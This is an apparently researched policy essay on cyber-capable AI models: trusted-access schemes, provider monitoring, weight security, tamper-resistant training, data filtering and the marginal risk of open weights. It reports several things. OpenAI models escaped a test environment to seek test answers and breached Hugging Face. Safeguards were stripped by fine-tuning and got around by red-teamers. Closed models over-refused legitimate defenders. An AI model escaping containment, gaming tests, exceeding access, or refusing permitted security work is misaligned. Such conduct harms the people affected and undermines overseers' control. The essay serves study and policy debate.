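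In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the best available tools. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at developing exploits. By then only a small share of the people Anthropic wanted to reach could have used its model.

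Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a larger, three-level scheme that the company opened on 6 October. Members of Project Glasswing move to the highest level.

| Level | Work allowed | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
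| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must supply a registration number and confirm that they follow certain security practices. Those applying for Red Team Access must also prove that they do red teaming. Anthropic forbids some uses at every level, including extortion and attacks that destroy large amounts of data. It can reduce or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its rules.

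OpenAI gave more people access from the start. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that the company was focusing less on restricting what its models could do and more on verifying who used them. OpenAI planned to offer its hacking tools to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Vetted users see fewer refusals, though the company still restricts requests that could cause real harm.

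OpenAI has been more cautious with its strongest model. It released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to selected customers in the upper level of Daybreak, its programme for defenders, and plans to extend it to everyone at that level. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) attributes the restriction to fears that the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks. *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the model developed working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, against 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same test setup. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high-severity.

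eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai's version of trusted access limited GLM-5.3's most sensitive exploit features to vetted partners. Two weeks later, the company released the weights, which made the limits mostly ineffective. Z.ai can still restrict those features on its own service, but anyone it turns away can download the weights.

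Vetting an organisation also doesn't guarantee control over who can access the model. In April 2026 a group of outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to a Bloomberg investigation described by Fortune (2026). They had reportedly used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating. The breach was serious, but Anthropic could still cut off the outsiders' access because the model was running on computers that it or its suppliers controlled.

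### Did being watched deter attackers?

Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, argues that provider-side controls discouraged attackers even when they did not block them. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, written shortly after GLM-5.2's release in June 2026, he writes that attackers could create fake accounts and persuade a closed model to help, but the provider still recorded what they did. If someone later discovered the attack, those records could reveal the attackers' methods, goals and targets. Saxe thinks this risk helped to limit attackers' use of AI agents over the previous nine months.

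He thinks GLM-5.2 removed that risk because attackers could run a capable agent privately on a server with eight GPUs. He expects criminals to start selling one another access to such models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. He therefore sees little sense in restricting Mythos, since this keeps defenders from a model whose provider monitors for misuse around the clock, while attackers can use one that nobody monitors. He would give defenders much wider access to the best closed models, even if some attackers occasionally gained access too.

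The espionage campaign supports part of this argument, because Anthropic's records exposed the group's methods and targets, and Anthropic published an account of them. But the group had accepted that risk, and others still do. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware research, lists 37 of Anthropic's tracking labels for suspected attackers under the company's September 2026 report on misuse. Being watched clearly does not deter everyone, but there is no way to tell from these cases how many people it did deter, because someone who never used Claude left no record.

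Saxe may slightly overestimate GLM-5.2. He cites reports that it matched or nearly matched GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whereas CAISI found that its hacking ability matched that of the older Opus 4.6. The difference hardly affects his argument, because he says agents that can work through long tasks arrived with Opus 4.5, which GLM-5.2 roughly matched on AISI's simulated network.

A stronger objection is that something other than surveillance may have held attackers back, such as the lack of skill that Jason Baker described to Axios. If lack of skill was the main obstacle, private access would make little difference at first. A reader commenting on Saxe's essay wondered why criminals had not made more use of DeepSeek's V4 models, which were already open and capable. The reader suggested that large models are hard to run privately and that the companies hosting them monitor their customers.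 The second reason supports Saxe's argument about surveillance.

Nathan Lambert found that little had visibly changed by early October, but this is only weak evidence against Saxe, since attackers who switched to private models would be hard to trace. Deterrence is a plausible benefit of closed models, but nobody has measured it.

### What the controls cost honest users

Strict safeguards can keep defenders from doing their work. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many requests that SaferAI could not finish its hacking tests on the model, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in because closed American models had declined to help. Trusted access reduces this problem, but Anthropic warns that its filters may still block permitted work by approved users. High demand was also pushing reviews for Red Team Access past the two-week target, so an organisation that applies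 only after discovering a break-in may get access too late.

*Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that vetting favours large companies over the volunteers who maintain the open-source software those companies depend on. Anthropic's scheme partly addresses this by accepting individual maintainers for Defense Access. They can use it to confirm a flaw, but only organisations can apply for the level that covers exploit development.

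Safeguards also vary between providers, since a company that keeps its weights private can build good safeguards but may not. FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that it got around the safeguards of two of four leading closed models but failed with the other two.

Logging requires customers to trust the provider with their data. Banks, hospitals and law firms often have to limit who sees their information, and many objected to Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule. The company had restricted staff access to flagged conversations and similar cases, and recorded each access. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company began letting eligible customers use these models without data retention until a new system is ready. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced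 its own system for checking safety without keeping customers' requests.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the new system will let the customer keep the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software looks for patterns of misuse and sends warnings to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read the data. This should help a bank whose password has been stolen or whose employee is misusing the model. It would be much less useful if the customer itself were the attacker, because the warning would go to the people responsible. The system therefore depends on Anthropic choosing trustworthy customers.

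### Keeping the weights from thieves

All these controls depend on the weights staying on computers that the provider or its partners control. A theft would have much the same effect as publication, except that only the thief would benefit at first.

In 2024 RAND published a study of how to prevent the theft of model weights. It identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The study also set out five levels of security. A company at level 1 can resist amateurs, one at level 3 can resist criminal syndicates or disloyal employees, and one at level 5 can resist a state that has made it a top target.

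AI companies do not say publicly which level they have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading companies had nearly completed level 2 and were moving towards level 3, and that a few might be starting on level 4. If that is still right, their weights are reasonably safe from ordinary criminals but not from a determined state.

Even well-guarded weights do not keep a model's abilities exclusive, because competitors can learn how it was made. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's approach to this know-how. A company can keep weights on a few secure servers, but its methods exist in code, documents, conversations and employees' memories. Experts consulted for the paper thought that even weak attackers could exploit human mistakes, such as a researcher saying too much at a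 conference. Protecting these methods against the strongest states would require measures such as isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel, and companies might need government help.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continues, a competitor will need only

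(1/2)^(24/8) = 1/8

of the original computing power to match a model after two years, without stealing anything. Protecting weights from theft is therefore most valuable while a model is new and few others can train one as good.

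## Can weights be published in a form that resists misuse?

Once a model's weights are public, the main safeguard left is its training to refuse harmful requests, which fine-tuning can undo. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open language models to disable their safeguards. The survey concludes that enough retraining can defeat any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make harmful changes difficult and expensive.

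Current open-weight models are far from resisting misuse. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of alteration on 21 of them, including five with extra defences. It scored how fully and convincingly each altered model answered harmful requests, from 0 to 1. An alteration counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test, because a model that answers everything badly is little use to an attacker. Under the most effective alteration, every model scored above 0.74. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, were no more resistant than the small ones. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, so a company can damage a model's safeguards by accident.

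Casper and colleagues describe five technical approaches to the problem. They also read the technical reports on ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 to see which approaches the developers mentioned. The table adds companion filters, which they treat separately.

| Approach | What it assumes | Model families reporting it, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | The dangerous ability comes from text that a developer can recognise and leave out | 6 |
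| Tamper-resistant training | The developer can anticipate attackers' methods, and attackers have limited budgets | 0 |
| Testing with deliberate retraining | Testers try as hard as a real attacker would | 1 |
| Staged release | Problems show up before the last stage | 0 |
| Tracking altered copies | Copies stay recognisable, and people post them publicly | 0 |
| Companion filters | Whoever runs the model wants a filter | At least 3 |

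A developer may use a method without reporting it. But the six reports that mention filtering are weaker evidence than they look, because some give it only a sentence or two and others describe later training rather than the original data.

### Making harmful retraining costly

Tamper-resistant training tries to turn the published weights into a bad starting point for anyone who wants to retrain them for harm. The best-known method is TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) presented in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. The developer simulates an attacker who retrains the model for a few steps, measures how well the attack worked, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack works less well. Over many rounds, the method tries to minimise

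*a* × (success of the simulated attacks) + *b* × (damage to general ability)

where *a* and *b* set the importance of each goal. The second term is necessary because a model with random weights would resist attacks very well but be useless.

How the researchers measured an attack's success mattered a great deal. When they trained the model to make the attacker's errors as large as possible, it resisted only the first few steps of the simulated attack, but training it to be as uncertain as possible about dangerous topics worked for the whole attack. They tested the finished models against up to 26 attacks and reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of retraining. They assumed that an attacker would spend far less than the cost of training a model from scratch.

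Other researchers soon questioned such results. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined TAR and a similar defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that durability is very hard to test, and that published tests can easily make a safeguard look stronger than it is. They warned developers and policymakers not to rely on these methods yet. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

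In Hossain and colleagues' tests, TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12, but the protected model scored only about 18% on a general knowledge test, compared with 45% for the original. Of the 27 points lost, 8 came from failing to follow the required answer format and 19 from wrong answers. The team also applied seven defences to each of three models, and none reliably withstood the full range of attacks without making the model much less useful. Some did better against a deliberately weakened attack, and one, after careful adjustment, cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model. That defence might help a company whose fine-tuning data contain a little harmful material, but it would not stop a determined attacker.

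### Deep Ignorance

TAR is meant to block access to knowledge that a model already has. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that had never learned the dangerous material would resist retraining better. The team came from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

The researchers first searched the training data for terms associated with hazardous biology. About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. The stricter of their two filters discarded the rest. The milder one also discarded them for most of the training, but in the final stage it used a small language model to check them and kept those that looked harmless. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

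The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered data as a comparison. To measure dangerous knowledge safely, the researchers used multiple-choice questions on related but less sensitive biology. Choosing the longest of the four options gave the right answer 46% of the time, so the researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not clearly lower their scores on unrelated subjects, common sense or reading comprehension.

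The filtered models also showed substantial resistance to retraining on the kind of text removed from their training data. This resistance held for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as for models with the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those later defences, but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

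The main weakness appeared when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, stopped models from using the summaries, so it complemented filtering. But no model withstood retraining combined with information supplied in the prompt.

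O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper can also read it without a model, which limits how much this weakness helps an attacker. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search for specialist information better than beginners do, and the same may be true of models. If so, a model that lacks specialist knowledge would still be less useful than one that has it, even with a search engine. They know of no test of this in large models.

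The team also tried training models on false information about dangerous biology. This often raised the filtered models' scores instead of lowering them, perhaps because the false texts still taught them the subject's vocabulary.

### What it costs to undo a filter

Ten thousand steps of retraining cost little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker with suitable training text could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to obtain. The developers of the biology questions spent more than $200,000 on them and the accompanying collections of documents, and assembling material for an actual weapon would take rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how much the difficulty of obtaining such text would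 hinder an attacker.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data would do little to prevent misuse of models trained on biological data, because most of the relevant data are public. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of up to 3 billion weights, with and without proteins from viruses. As the models grew, those trained without viral data improved only 36% as much as the others at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but about as much on other proteins. Further training on the missing data restored the largest model's lost performance for under $80. Evo 2's developers relied on the same kind of filter when they left many viruses out of the DNA model's training data. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't enough for such models, and that governments or developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

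Better filtering of training data can make misuse harder. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An unfiltered model could have matched the medical-text performance of their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion weights, with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, which eases the worry that a model must understand a subject to know when to decline.

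Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with training that actively made the model worse at medical text. In a model with about 1 billion weights, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to undo this, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone. That is a twentyfold improvement, but the model had learned from about 20 billion tokens in total:

2.09 million ÷ 20 billion ≈ 0.01%

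The attacker therefore needed only a tiny fraction of the original training. These token counts cannot be compared directly with those from *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical text rather than how well it answered questions.

Filtering has the best evidence of the five approaches, but all of that evidence comes from small models. GLM-5.3 has more than 100 times as many weights as the *Deep Ignorance* models. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models in Rathi and Radford's tests and among the protein models, but larger models may also learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses. How the data is filtered also matters, since OpenAI saw no clear benefit when it halved some of the biological data for gpt-oss.

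### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works when an ability depends on precise facts found in a small part of the training data. Dangerous biology depends on such facts, and a model does not need them to write software or summarise contracts. Filtering has worked less well against toxic language, which a model can produce without specialist knowledge.

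Even in the sciences, a filter also removes some useful knowledge. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medicine raised a measure of error by 1.27 on medical questions and by 0.44 on biology questions, although the researchers had wanted to protect the model's knowledge of biology.

The overlap is much greater in hacking, where defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. Removing text about software flaws would therefore also make a model worse at defending software. Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

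Filtering training documents also can't remove a skill that a model learns by trial and error. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's hacking this way, by letting it practise after the main training. A developer could leave out that practice, but general training in programming may teach some of the same skills.

Someone also has to decide what counts as dangerous. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same methods can remove historical events or political views from a model. A government or company that filters a public dataset can influence the models other developers train on it, without those developers knowing. Developers therefore have a reason to publish what they remove, although a detailed list of dangerous documents could help an attacker.

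### Companion filters and staged release

Alibaba (Qwen3Guard), IBM (Granite Guardian) and NVIDIA (NemoGuard) also publish separate filters like Mistral's Shieldstral. These filters can help a company that hosts an open model for customers, but an attacker can leave them out.

A staged release gives a developer time to find problems before it publishes the weights, which can't be undone. Z.ai tried to do this with its two-week delay. Casper and colleagues also consider technical ways to create intermediate stages. A developer could publish part of a model and keep the rest on its own servers. This would slow the model down, because the two parts would have to exchange data for every token. Researchers also don't yet know how easily an outsider could reconstruct the missing part. Alternatively, a developer could release the model in encrypted form, so that users need the developer's help to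 run it. Current methods can handle only tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than GLM-5.3 has.

These stages are useful only if the developer is willing to change its plans. A company that has announced a release date for its weights may find it hard to cancel the release, particularly if its competitors publish theirs.

### Testing before release

OpenAI tested gpt-oss by retraining it to be harmful, and Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported such a test before release. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) likewise found no public sign that developers of open models were thoroughly testing them without safeguards. They noted that Meta generally published no figures on its Llama models' dangerous abilities.

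The result of such a test depends on what kind of attacker the testers assume. OpenAI assumed an attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing, while the developers of TAR gave 500 steps of retraining as an example of a reasonable limit. A model could pass one test and fail the other. Zhang recommends that developers state their assumptions about the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before they begin, so that readers can see which attackers a test covered.

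A developer can use these tests to learn what it would be releasing, but they don't make the weights safer. The tests are most useful while the developer can still decide not to publish.

### Tracking altered copies

Researchers can try to track a published model as people modify and share it. A developer can help by building a watermark, a hidden identifying pattern, into the weights. But according to Casper and colleagues, common changes such as fine-tuning, compression or merging two models can make current watermarks undetectable.

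Researchers can also compare weights to work out which model descends from which. This is cheap for two models but not for a whole website. Comparing every pair among 10,000 models would take

10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 50 million comparisons

and people upload new models every day. Current methods also struggle with models that have several parents, or that someone made by distillation.

Better tracking would help sites such as Hugging Face find and remove models that break their rules, and would show researchers how far harmful versions had spread, but it would not detect copies on private computers. In principle, developers could also prove mathematically how they trained a model, for example that they left certain data out. Users could then check a claim about filtering without seeing the data, but such a proof is still far too expensive for a model trained on trillions of tokens.

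## Do the benefits of publishing capable weights outweigh the risks?

Determined retraining can remove any current safeguard, so a developer that publishes a capable model has to accept that some people will misuse it. For most models, the benefits easily outweigh that risk. The serious dispute is about the few open-weight models that come close to the best closed ones at hacking or dangerous biology, and about how much attackers could have done without them.

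### What people gain from public weights

Safety research is one of the strongest arguments for publishing weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide by Concordia AI and Z.ai, that some research into how models work needs the weights, which an API does not provide. Hossain and colleagues could test how well models resist tampering only because they could download the models. With published weights, outsiders can also check a developer's claims and attack a model with the same tools a criminal would use. A developer could instead give the weights only to vetted researchers, but it would then control who could scrutinize its model.

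Public weights let people keep sensitive data on their own machines, work without an internet connection and adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya also lists regulated work and authorised security testing as legitimate uses.

Users of open-weight models also pay only for computing, but few studies have measured how much this helps the economy. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) infers a benefit from related fields, citing an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. That figure covers decades of freely shared code, so it is weak evidence of what one more frontier model is worth.

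Dependence on suppliers became a practical concern in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to switch off two of its models. No government could cut off a company running GLM-5.2 on its own server this way. Published weights can't be recalled, which makes publishing them risky but also protects honest users from decisions made by a supplier or a foreign state.

The broadest argument for publishing weights is that a few firms should not control such an important technology. Publication helps with this, but it spreads the use of AI more than the ability to build it, because very few companies can afford to train a frontier model. It can also leave many products dependent on the same few open models, and Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in one of those models then spreads to every product that relies on it.

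### Hugging Face's investigation

The best evidence that defenders need open weights comes from a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an AI agent system that got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the log with leading closed models. They had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers. They reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days, without sending the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside the company.

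On 21 July OpenAI announced that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had carried out the attack. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the models had escaped from a test environment and were looking for the answers to the test. Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the evaluation. Closed weights therefore did not prevent this attack, and closed models' safeguards hindered the response. If Hugging Face had sent its logs to OpenAI for analysis, it would unknowingly have given the evidence to the company whose models had broken in.

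Still, the case does not justify publishing all weights. Trusted access could have solved the problem of refusals, but the data would still have left the company. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its programme for defenders, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was no argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack.

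Hugging Face also needed a model to read logs, not write exploits, so GLM-5.2 was good enough even though it scored less than half as high as Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. The case is therefore strong evidence for publishing models like GLM-5.2, but weaker evidence for publishing one with far greater hacking ability. Smaller organisations may benefit less. One reader of the disclosure asked whether companies without a large GPU server could do the same.

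### The open letter

On 24 July, eight days after the disclosure, Hugging Face and 24 other organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and IBM, published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The timing had more to do with US policy than with the disclosure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, news reports four days earlier had said the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models.

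The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, strengthen competition and let customers control their own data. They acknowledge "real and distinct risks", but reply that closed models can also fail or be breached, in ways outsiders cannot see. They add that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to help start-ups and researchers get computing power. They defend distillation as a normal technique but accept targeted laws against unlawful extraction from closed models.

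Many signatories would profit from this policy. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Dell sells servers, Microsoft rents out computing power, and Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models. Meta and Mistral publish models themselves. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, signed within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Self-interest is a harder explanation for their support, but they gave up little by signing, because the letter does not commit anyone to publishing a model. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

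The letter calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", but investigators can rarely tell when an attacker has used a downloaded model. Under this standard, open models could cause considerable harm before anyone demonstrated it.

### Amodei and Brockman

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on its website on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He also argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

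Amodei does think open weights may be riskier than closed ones. He doubts the signatories' claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while making and distributing a defence would take years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and an exemption for weaker ones.

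Amodei wrote that testing should settle whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk. People sometimes summarise his position as a demand that the most dangerous models stay closed, which goes further than he did, but his proposals could have that effect. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes letting the government block a model that poses unacceptable risks in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. A model might pass if its provider kept it closed, filtered requests and banned abusers, but fail if the developer planned to publish the weights, because those protections would disappear.

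Amodei's position also suits his company, Anthropic, which sells closed models and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as alone in defending a business model that Google and OpenAI share. Amodei also wants tighter limits on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, both of which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But he opposed the ban that would have most directly shielded Anthropic from them. Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's worries about hacking credible, but warns that restrictions could favour large AI companies and would not keep advanced abilities from sophisticated attackers.

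OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, sounded more alarmed in August, although his company had signed the letter. He wrote in *The Defender's Window* that an open-weight model due at the end of the month "seems likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* identifies the model as GLM-5.3. Brockman urged organisations to use AI to find and fix their own security flaws before attackers found them.

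Brockman did not ask anyone to stop the release. In July he had told reporters that having more models was good, according to 杨's *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发* ("Jensen Huang posts first, Musk reposts"). His advice in August also promoted OpenAI's products, though he noted that competitors sell similar ones. He and Hugging Face both told defenders to have an AI model ready before an investigation, but he recommended applying for OpenAI's trusted access, while Hugging Face recommended a model that defenders run themselves.

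### How to measure the added risk

These disagreements depend largely on what a release adds to the risk that already exists. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this marginal risk and propose six steps for assessing it. Take the danger that criminals will use GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox repairs into attacks:

1. *Identify the threat.* A criminal without expert skills builds a web page that reads visitors' files.
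2. *Estimate the existing risk.* Skilled attackers can already study repairs by hand, and some may get help from closed models.
3. *Consider existing defences.* Firefox releases updates every week, but some users install them late.
4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* Epoch AI's experiments showed that GLM-5.3 can build such attacks. To learn how much it added, researchers would need to run the same test on the models that attackers already had.
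5. *Ask how easily defenders can respond.* Mozilla could keep repairs private until it is ready to deliver them.
6. *State the assumptions.* For the newest versions, the criminal also needs an unpublished flaw.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to say how much open models added to risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives.

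The fourth step requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the answer. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own test. The table shows that score minus the score of each of four possible baselines.

| Baseline | Score | Tester | What GLM-5.3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 24.4 | Z.ai | 30.0 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 32 | UK AISI and CAISI | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed, on general sale) | 40.7 | CAISI | 13.7 |
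| Mythos Preview (closed, restricted) | 57.2 | CAISI | −2.8 |

Different testers produced these scores, so small differences mean little, but a 22-point gap is too large to explain this way. GLM-5.3 was a big step up from the best earlier open model in the table, but it added nothing beyond Mythos Preview. The result would be similar for Mythos 5, because GLM-5.3 also trailed Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, in Z.ai's comparison.

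The right baseline is whatever the attacker could actually have used. Suppose an attacker has a probability *p* of getting Mythos Preview's full help and otherwise has to use Kimi K3. The expected baseline is

*p* × 57.2 + (1 − *p*) × 32

If *p* is 10%, the baseline is 34.5 and GLM-5.3 adds about 20 points. If *p* is 50%, it adds about 10 points, and it adds nothing only if *p* is at least 89%. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so *p* was probably close to zero for an ordinary criminal. A state with strong models of its own might have lost little by waiting.

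Closed models that anyone can pay to use fall in between. They are a realistic baseline only if attackers can get around their safeguards. FAR.AI did so with some companies' models but not others. Weak safeguards at one company therefore make a competitor's open release look less risky, because attackers already have an alternative.

Benchmark scores also don't directly measure harm. Kimi K3 scored points on ExploitBench without ever gaining full control of the target program. An improvement that turns partial exploits into complete ones matters more than one that only gets a model further into tasks it still fails.

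The risks and benefits of publishing GLM-5.3 also depend on how soon a similar model would have appeared without it. In November Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's newest tests. If Moonshot AI would have done so anyway, GLM-5.3 gave attackers such abilities only two or three months early, and its marginal risk is the extra harm in those months. The same reasoning limits the benefits, because honest users would also have had a similar model by November. A fair comparison has to use the same baseline for both, since people who count only a release's marginal risk but credit it with all the benefits of open AI will almost always favour publication.

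### When small increases add up

Judging each release only by its marginal risk can hide a large total increase, as Wallace and colleagues warned. Tse and colleagues raise the same objection, citing Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report*. The 2026 scores from the joint British and American test illustrate the problem. Kimi K3 scored only 8 points more than GLM-5.2, so its developer could have called the added risk modest. GLM-5.3 then scored 22 points more than Kimi K3. The best open score had risen by 30 points in less than three months, but a comparison of GLM-5.3 with Kimi K3 alone would have counted only 22 of them.

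Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, make a similar complaint about OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI published it partly because it was not much more dangerous than existing models, a baseline they call "a moving target". They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without publishing comparable tests. They also say OpenAI decided without outside oversight. METR reviewed OpenAI's method but had no power over the decision.

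One reply is that a developer controls only its own release. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 would still have been available if Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.3, so it makes little sense to hold Z.ai responsible for all 30 points. This argument works well for judging what one company's decision changes, but it doesn't help a government that has to prepare for the total or set a limit that applies to everyone.

Defenders may also improve in the meantime. Tse and colleagues argue that the same model can be too dangerous for one society and acceptable for a better-prepared one, so a limit set in 2026 may be too strict by 2028. This argument is strongest for hacking, where defenders can use new models to fix flaws. It is weaker for biology, where Amodei expects defence to take years even in the best case.

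A better approach keeps the marginal comparison but adds a limit that does not change with each release. Tse and colleagues recommend something similar. They want developers to regularly review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold, and they use "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes that apply regardless of what other models can do. Someone still has to choose the limit, and in biology nobody yet knows which test score corresponds to a real increase in danger.

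### Tiered release

Several proposals fall between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Özcan and colleagues want stricter conditions for more capable models. A developer would publish weights only with credible evidence that it or others can control the risks. In high-stakes fields, only verified users might receive the weights.

Özcan and colleagues reverse the burden of proof in the industry letter. They would keep models closed until someone demonstrates safety, rather than open until someone demonstrates harm. Few capable models would qualify if developers had to rely only on built-in safeguards for that evidence, so Özcan and colleagues also count preparations in society, such as stricter screening of DNA orders.

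Tse and colleagues divide models into three zones:

- *Green:* the risk is broadly acceptable even after someone has removed the safeguards. The developer can publish the weights.
- *Yellow:* the risk is tolerable only with further measures. The developer releases the model in stages, limits access to vetted users, or offers it through an API while it evaluates the weights.
- *Red:* the model crosses a red line. The developer suspends the release.

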